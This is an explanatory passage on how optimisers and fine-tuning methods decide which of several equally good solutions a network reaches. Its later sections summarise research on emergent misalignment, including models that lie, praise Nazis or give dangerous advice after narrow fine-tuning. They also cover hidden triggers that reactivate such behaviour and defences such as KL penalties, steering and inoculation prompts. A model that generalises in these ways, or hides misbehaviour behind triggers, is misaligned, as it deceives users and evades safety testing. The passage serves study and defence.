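Changing the optimiser leaves both the data and the loss as they were. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should design optimisers to reach particular kinds of solution, even when this makes training slower. Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix $P$, the preconditioner:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta P\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, so it rescales each parameter separately. Shampoo uses a non-diagonal one, which also accounts for how parameters act together.

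Each component of a gradient measures the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. When many parameters could correct the same error, they all move at once and overshoot, and later steps have to undo the excess. Pascanu and colleagues believe that this wasted movement spreads the network's internal activity over more dimensions than the task requires. A non-diagonal preconditioner would reduce the waste and produce a more compact representation. This would leave more unused dimensions for a later task, so learning it would interfere less with what the network has already learned.

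In the two-weight model of the photographs, gradient descent overshoots when the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 1. Its first step from (0, 0) goes to (1, 1), which predicts 2 instead of 1. A preconditioner that accounts for both weights together reaches (0.5, 0.5) in one step. But gradient descent with a smaller learning rate also ends at (0.5, 0.5), so removing the overshoot does not change the solution.

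The same is true of linear regression in general. When the weights start at zero, a preconditioner built from the Hessian keeps them in the span of the data, so training reaches the same smallest-norm fit as gradient descent. A diagonal preconditioner, which rescales each weight separately, can change the fit, as in the first section. The argument for compact representations depends on how nonlinear networks behave, which only experiments can settle for now.

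Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels in a different fixed order. They compared SGD, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) and Shampoo over ten seeds, using the same starting weights for all three in each trial. After the last task, the Shampoo networks did best on average across the three tasks. Their hidden activity also had a lower effective rank, meaning it varied substantially in fewer directions.

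A second experiment trained a two-layer network on two digits at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, for one epoch per pair. With Adam, the network was accurate only on the last pair by the end. With Shampoo, it also forgot earlier pairs but kept some accuracy on them. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference.

Forgetting is a form of selection if one considers only the loss on the last task, because many networks fit that task and only some of them still perform the earlier ones. The runs shared starting weights, so lucky starts cannot explain the results. In the permuted-pixel experiment, Pascanu and colleagues also tuned each optimiser separately to allow for differences in speed.

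However, the experiments used test error to decide when to stop training on each task, so the networks may have had different training losses. Tuning can also affect forgetting directly, since an optimiser that fits a new task with smaller weight changes will usually disturb less of what the network had already learned. A stronger test would compare the optimisers at equal loss on the last task and over a range of distances moved by the weights.

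The evidence that compact representations cause the benefit is weaker. In the permuted-pixel experiment, the better networks had activity in fewer dimensions. In the digit-pair experiment, the better networks' features for different classes pointed in less similar directions than Adam's. These findings are compatible because a large component shared by all classes makes their features more similar without adding to the variation between them. But dimensionality and similarity between classes are different properties, and neither experiment changed one while holding the other fixed.

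### An optimiser that favours sparse solutions

Pascanu and colleagues' other example is a preconditioner that favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. It scales each weight's step by $|\theta_i|^\beta$, so small weights move slowly and training fits the data mainly by changing large ones. They derived it from Powerpropagation, a method that replaces each weight with a power of another parameter and makes networks much easier to prune.

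Suppose three runs of the photograph model start from weights (0.2, 0.1) and take very small steps. Ordinary gradient descent adds 0.35 to both weights and ends at (0.55, 0.45). With $\beta = 1$, the ratio between the weights stays at 2, and the run ends at about (0.67, 0.33). With $\beta = 2$, it ends at about (0.84, 0.16). All three runs reach zero loss from the same start, so their solutions differ only because of the update rule. The start still determines which weight ends up larger, and a run from (0.1, 0.2) would give the background the larger weight.

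An equivalent change to how the network is parameterised would have the same effect, and Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge this as an objection to treating the optimiser as special. They reply that changing the optimiser can be easier, especially for a pretrained model whose architecture is already fixed. The equivalence also means that an optimiser's name alone does not determine its bias, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a claim about this bias is incomplete unless it specifies how the network is parameterised and normalised. For example, Powerpropagation loses much of its benefit with standard Adam, because Adam's rescaling counteracts the slow movement of small weights.

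### Adam and Muon

Many recent comparisons involve Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients, then makes the singular values of the averaged gradient matrix approximately equal. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If the averaged gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.1, Muon changes the weights by about the same amount in both directions, while gradient descent changes them 100 times as much in the first direction as in the second.

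Such comparisons are hard to interpret when training speeds differ. In the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), an image generator with about a billion parameters reached a training loss of 0.41 after 257,000 steps with Muon and AdamW combined, and after 385,000 with AdamW alone. If both runs were stopped at the same step, the networks would therefore have different losses. Each setting was run only once.

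The ranking of optimisers can also reverse during training. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) trained a two-layer network on MNIST for 590 steps. Muon lowered the loss fastest at first, but after about 400 steps its loss kept oscillating while Adam's continued to fall. Adam also overtook Muon in test accuracy. A run that switched from Muon to Adam at step 40 reached a lower training loss than Adam alone. Stopping at step 100 instead of step 590 could therefore reverse the conclusion about which optimiser finds better solutions.

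Longer training removes some of this difficulty. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) compared five optimisers over 300 epochs with a batch size of 16. Adam, AdamW and Muon all ended with a validation accuracy of 88.6 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for SGD with momentum and 69.9 percent for plain SGD. Equal accuracy doesn't mean that Adam, AdamW and Muon reached the same function, and the gap to SGD could partly reflect the choice of learning rates.

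*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares the two optimisers in a toy model that can be solved exactly. The paper derives the loss under each optimiser as a function of time and proves that each reaches a given loss at exactly one moment. Comparing the learned weights at those two moments removes the effect of training speed. Experimenters can make the same comparison in ordinary networks if they save checkpoints often enough during training.

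Theory gives another reason to expect different solutions in classification. The weights keep growing under the usual classification loss, so in the long run their direction matters more than their size. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that both optimisers tend towards directions with a large margin relative to the size of the weights. That size is the largest absolute weight for Adam and the spectral norm, the most that a layer's matrix can stretch an input, for Muon.

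A linear classifier with two weights and one training example shows how the choice of norm can change predictions. The example has inputs 2 and 1 and a positive label. If the largest absolute weight is limited, the weight direction (1, 1) gives the largest margin. If the spectral norm is limited, which for a single row of weights is the ordinary L2 norm, the best direction is (2, 1). The weights can be scaled so that both classifiers have exactly the same training loss. But for a new example with inputs 1 and −1.5, (2, 1) gives a positive score and (1, 1) a negative one.

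The theorem for Adam requires a decreasing learning rate and a smooth network in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power. This excludes ordinary ReLU networks. The limit also satisfies only the first-order conditions for the largest margin, so another direction may have a larger margin. The theorem shows that the optimiser can affect the final classifier, but not how large the effect is after a realistic amount of training.

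Better optimisation and selection are especially hard to separate when the target is an internal mechanism. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks to draw a picture, such as a skull, from the coordinates of its pixels. Users of the website Picbreeder had already evolved networks that draw the same pictures with separate, reusable parts, so a well-organised solution was known to exist. Gradient training can match such a picture closely but usually produces a tangled network. Even when Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's special wiring and retrained the other weights, training never recovered the original solution.

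Each network's score came from changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Removing duplicate hidden units and then retraining raised the score above zero, while three standard pruning methods left it at zero with the same number of weights. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and was lower in both shallower and deeper networks. Networks trained with Muon scored higher than those trained with Adam, but they also reached a lower training loss, and the gap in scores followed the gap in loss. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that Muon tends to reach well-organised solutions than that it fits these pictures more closely.

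## Experiments on fine-tuning language models

The experiments in the last section mostly trained small networks from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and trains it further on a much smaller dataset. Runs from the same pretrained model usually stay in one region of low loss, although the BERT networks that fell into two clusters were an exception. What a language model learned in pretraining can also influence which solution fine-tuning reaches.

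In these experiments, the competing solutions are different ways to generalise from the same fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about every subject.

### A narrow and a general solution

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models also began to lie, praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues built new narrowly harmful datasets to study it. They report that experts surveyed before Betley's paper was published had found the result highly unexpected.

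In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues forced a model to learn narrow misalignment to find out why broad misalignment is so common. They first fine-tuned a chat model in the ordinary way on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions. Adding good advice from other domains did not separate the two behaviours. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice, and when they diluted the bad advice enough to remove the broad misalignment, it gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

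A penalty on changed behaviour outside medicine did separate them:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{other}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

$\theta_0$ is the original chat model and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the two models' predictions of the next token. Soligo and colleagues computed it on examples from other domains that had a similar structure to the medical ones and included both good and bad answers. Training could therefore change the medical answers without this penalty, but any change elsewhere raised the loss. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

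With a lower penalty strength $\lambda$, some models also gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. But when Soligo and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuned parameters by a larger factor, the broad misbehaviour appeared. These models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show. Scaling did not have this effect on models trained with a stronger penalty, and only those models count as narrow in the comparisons below.

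Training for many epochs on a handful of examples could also produce a narrow model. With the smallest trainable adapter, this took about four examples. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Loss, size and robustness

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three forms, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed vector that they added to the layer's activity. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition $BA$, where the rank is the number of columns of $B$ and rows of $A$. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

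They multiplied each trained vector or adapter by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed to be larger to reach their lowest loss, and even then they fitted the medical examples less well than the general solution did. Ordinary training therefore reaches the general solution partly because that solution lowers the loss further.

A model that misbehaves everywhere predicts bad medical advice better than one trained to misbehave only on medicine. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow model has to recognise medical questions, and its loss is very high on the ones it misses. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. A narrow model does the same on 98 percent of medical questions but fails to recognise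 the other 2 percent, where it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is about 0.24, more than twice as high.

This is still a hypothesis. Mixed datasets produced broad misbehaviour even when five sixths of the examples were good advice from other domains. Loss alone does not easily explain this result, because a model that gives bad advice everywhere should have a high loss on most of that data. Perhaps the model learned to behave well in the domains that the data covered and generalised its misbehaviour to the rest.

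The smaller size of the general solution could matter even if the losses were equal. In linear regression, gradient descent reaches the exact fit nearest to its starting point. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, it will favour a generalisation that requires only a small change to the pretrained model.

To test robustness, Soligo and colleagues replaced each set of trained parameters $x$ by

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

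where $y$ is random noise perpendicular to $x$. If $y$ has the same length as $x$, this rotates the parameters without changing their size, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ corresponds to a rotation of 30 degrees. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in all three forms. This result may not be fully independent of the one about size, because the same rotation moves a longer vector further.

### When the penalty is lifted

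Soligo and colleagues then removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training on the medical examples. The steering vector and the LoRA adapters all returned to the general solution. When they instead added the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, the model eventually became narrow.

In these runs, the loss function used at the end of training determined the outcome, regardless of the earlier training. In the double wells, by contrast, a run stayed in its well after the tilt was gone. A temporary penalty would also have a lasting effect in the photograph model, where no gradient moves the weights along the line of solutions.

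The penalty gave good control over which solution training reached, but the narrow solution did not persist under further training on the same data without the penalty. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites a later paper by Soligo and co-authors for the finding that very little of this training is enough to bring the broad misbehaviour back. An experimenter who stops training while the penalty is still active keeps the narrow model, but the weakness matters if someone trains it again.

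Soligo and colleagues had not yet measured the loss barrier between the two solutions, but in the reversion a training run went from one to the other. If the loss never rose much along the way, no high barrier separates them.

These runs continued on the harmful medical examples, so they do not show how long a narrow solution would last under unrelated training. Measurements of persistence can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. The models seemed to recover rapidly, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in response length.

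### Removing a concept during training

A penalty on all changes outside one domain suits the medical example because the wanted change is narrow. But developers often want a behaviour to generalise. For instance, a developer might want a model to answer in French everywhere without giving dangerous advice, even though the French training examples contain such advice. Three methods from 2025 try to block one generalisation while allowing others. Each changes the model or its prompt during fine-tuning and removes the change afterwards.

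Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, comes from Helena Casademunt and co-authors. It works on the residual stream, the vector of activity that passes from layer to layer in a transformer. The first step is to find directions in this vector that represent the unwanted concept. Casademunt and co-authors compared a model's activity before and after ordinary fine-tuning, extracted the main directions of change, and had a person or another model read text that activates each one. They then fine-tuned with the chosen directions removed:

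$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

where $h$ is the activity and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen directions. If $h = (3, 4)$ and the unwanted direction is the first axis, the result is (0, 4). The gradient loses the same component, so training cannot lower the loss by using that direction.

In the photograph model, setting the background input to zero during training would select the animal-only network, just as a first stage with blank backgrounds did. In a language model, the method depends on finding the right directions to set to zero. If the wanted behaviour also uses those directions, the model cannot learn it properly, and if other directions also represent the concept, training can still use them.

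*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested a version of CAFT on nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On average, this version gave a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the two methods described next. This is only moderate evidence against the original CAFT, because the tested version took its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, the confidence intervals were wide, and the paper was proposing a rival method.

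### Supplying a trait so that the weights need not learn it

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025, adds the unwanted direction instead of removing it. The direction is a persona vector, the difference between a model's average activity when it displays a trait and when it displays the opposite. During fine-tuning the activity at one layer becomes

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

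where $v$ is the persona vector and $\alpha$ sets the dose.

A model with two numbers shows why adding a trait can prevent its learning. Let $u$ be the strength of an unwanted trait and $v$ now the strength of a wanted one. Both start at 0, and the training examples display both at strength 1. If steering adds $c$ to the unwanted trait, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(u + c - 1)^2 + \tfrac12(v - 1)^2$$

Training ends at $u = 1 - c$ and $v = 1$. With $c = 1$, the weights learn only the wanted trait. With $c = 0.5$, they also learn half of the unwanted trait, and with $c = 1.5$, they also learn its opposite.

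Steering changes the loss so that a different network minimises it, which is a different kind of control from choosing between networks of equal loss. After the researchers remove the steering, the network with $u = 0$ and $v = 1$ no longer fits the original examples, with a loss of 0.5 on them. Further training on the same examples without steering would bring the unwanted trait back in this model.

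In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using data that taught either sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the traits to between 89 and 100 percent on the scoring scale. The strongest dose only partly suppressed them, lowering sycophancy to between 28 and 76 percent and hallucination to between 70 and 95 percent. General knowledge changed little, with accuracy on the MMLU exam varying by at most 2.1 points within any series of doses.

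The side effects were larger. After fine-tuning on hallucination data, the largest model complied with 91 percent of the harmful requests in one standard test, and the strongest steering cut this to 6 percent. Steering against sycophancy instead raised the same model's compliance on another set of unsafe requests from 42 to 59 percent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes could be noise, but the large ones show that the method can alter generalisations it was not meant to control.

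### Attributing a trait to an instruction

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) achieves a similar effect by adding to each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out at test time. The method needs no access to the model's internal activity.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and often in capitals. The instruction "You always capitalize your responses" suppressed the capitals instead of the Spanish. But suppressing Spanish also made GPT-4.1 capitalise less often, though this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

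The same approach worked on emergent misalignment. Models trained on flawed code, on cheating at tasks or on unpopular tastes in art became much less broadly misaligned if the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was present during training. They still displayed the narrow behaviour without the instruction. This result is closer than the Spanish experiment to a choice between generalisations of the same data, because the final model in the Spanish experiment no longer reproduces the training answers.

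Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. Several controls support this. An instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour did not work, so the meaning mattered. After they trained a model to associate the name Bob with Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

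If this explanation is right, an instruction should work better the more strongly it brings out the trait before training. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested this with examples that were both playful and brief. Training with an instruction to be brief made the model almost as playful as ordinary training did, but with almost none of the brevity. The paper also reports cases of overinoculation, in which an instruction brought out more of a trait than the training examples contained and training then reduced it. The two-number model predicts this for any $c$ above 1.

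Inoculation prompting fails when an instruction cannot produce the trait. Riché and colleagues tested it on hate speech, which the model refused to write, on a cipher the model had not yet learned, and on sycophancy in a model without instruction training. It was among the weakest methods in these three cases, while preventative steering succeeded in two. Their own method trains a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait, freezes it, and attaches it while a second adapter learns the task. Only the second adapter remains in the finished model. The method suppressed the trait in all three cases. Using a random adapter of the same size did not, so the benefit came from what the first adapter had learned.

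*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. This reduced both narrow and broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on risky advice. It was less effective than inoculation prompting on questions like those in training and about as effective on others.

### Comparing the costs

Preventing broad misbehaviour is easy if the model need not learn anything, so a fair comparison also has to measure learning. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on four harmful datasets and on harmless tasks, and summarised the methods as follows:

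| Method | Prevents broad misbehaviour | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow behaviour | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Preventative steering | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Inoculation prompting | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Random harmless examples | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Selected harmless examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The KL penalty blocked the narrow behaviour for Kaczér and colleagues but preserved it for Soligo and colleagues. This is likely because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training examples, so it opposed everything the model would have learned from them, while Soligo and colleagues applied it only outside medicine.

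Riché and colleagues applied the penalty to neutral examples, following *Selective Generalization*, which had also tried to confine bad medical advice to medicine. The penalty performed worst of the methods they compared. They wanted traits such as answering in French to generalise, but a penalty on any change outside the training data suppresses both wanted and unwanted generalisation.

Steering and inoculation have a weakness in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. A model given an evil persona during training may make such poor attempts that it never learns the task, as Kaczér and colleagues found with preventative steering. However, Riché and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75 to 90 percent in production training.

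The method in the last row of the table changes the training data, as the patterning experiments did. Kaczér and colleagues looked for harmless examples on which several deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model. They discarded refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent, and mixed the remaining examples into the harmful data. These examples raise the loss of the general solution but leave the loss of the narrow one mostly unchanged.

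### Behaviour that a test does not reach

A model can pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment and still have learned to apply the general solution under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of flawed code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was flawed code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. They then added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the code examples. This raised the rate to 25 percent, and to 22 percent when only a fifth of the data was flawed code.

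Later training on good data had a similar limitation. After training on 10,000 harmless examples, a model previously trained on flawed code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, about four in every thousand of its answers were still misaligned. This effect is small, but the original model gave no misaligned answers.

The low rates on standard questions seem to conflict with the medical experiments, where a sixth of the data was enough to cause broad misbehaviour. The datasets and models differ, and the tests may also differ in sensitivity. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined a similar disagreement in two Qwen models and traced much of it to the standard questions, because longer prompts gave substantially different rates of misalignment.

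Inoculation prompting can create new triggers for the behavior it is meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona whenever a question had a certain format, and inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, 9 of 10 runs suppressed the persona. Repeating the training instruction brought it back in nearly every answer, compared with 31 percent of answers in models without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back in many answers. Results varied widely between seeds. With one playful instruction, some runs never adopted the persona and others did so 90 percent of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona much more reliably.

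So inoculation may teach a model to misbehave in response to certain kinds of prompts, rather than teach it not to misbehave. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains which prompts trigger the misbehavior. The strongest triggers produced internal activity similar to that produced by the training instruction, and this similarity predicted their strength better than comparisons of the text alone. Training a model on its own responses weakens the triggers. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, it removed the effect of similar and opposite instructions on GPT-4.1 and roughly halved the effect of the training instruction itself, from 22 to 12 percent.

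If none of 480 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate on prompts like those tested is probably below about 0.6 percent, but the rate on other prompts is unknown. Riché and colleagues therefore also used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to search for prompts that cause harmful behaviour. They found no new triggers in the models trained with their basic adapter, but they call this weak evidence because a search can miss a trigger.

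Most of these methods also require someone to know the unwanted generalisation beforehand. Steering needs examples of the trait, concept ablation needs the directions that represent it, and selecting harmless data needs models that already misbehave. The KL penalty needs no description of the trait, but someone must still define the boundary outside which behaviour should stay the same.

Inoculation can work when the experimenter suspects that a hidden trigger exists but does not know what the model will do. Tan and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a secret marker. An instruction that mentioned an unusual behaviour after "an unusual token" largely prevented this, although it named neither the marker nor the behaviour. An instruction that mentioned an unusual behaviour but no trigger was much less effective.
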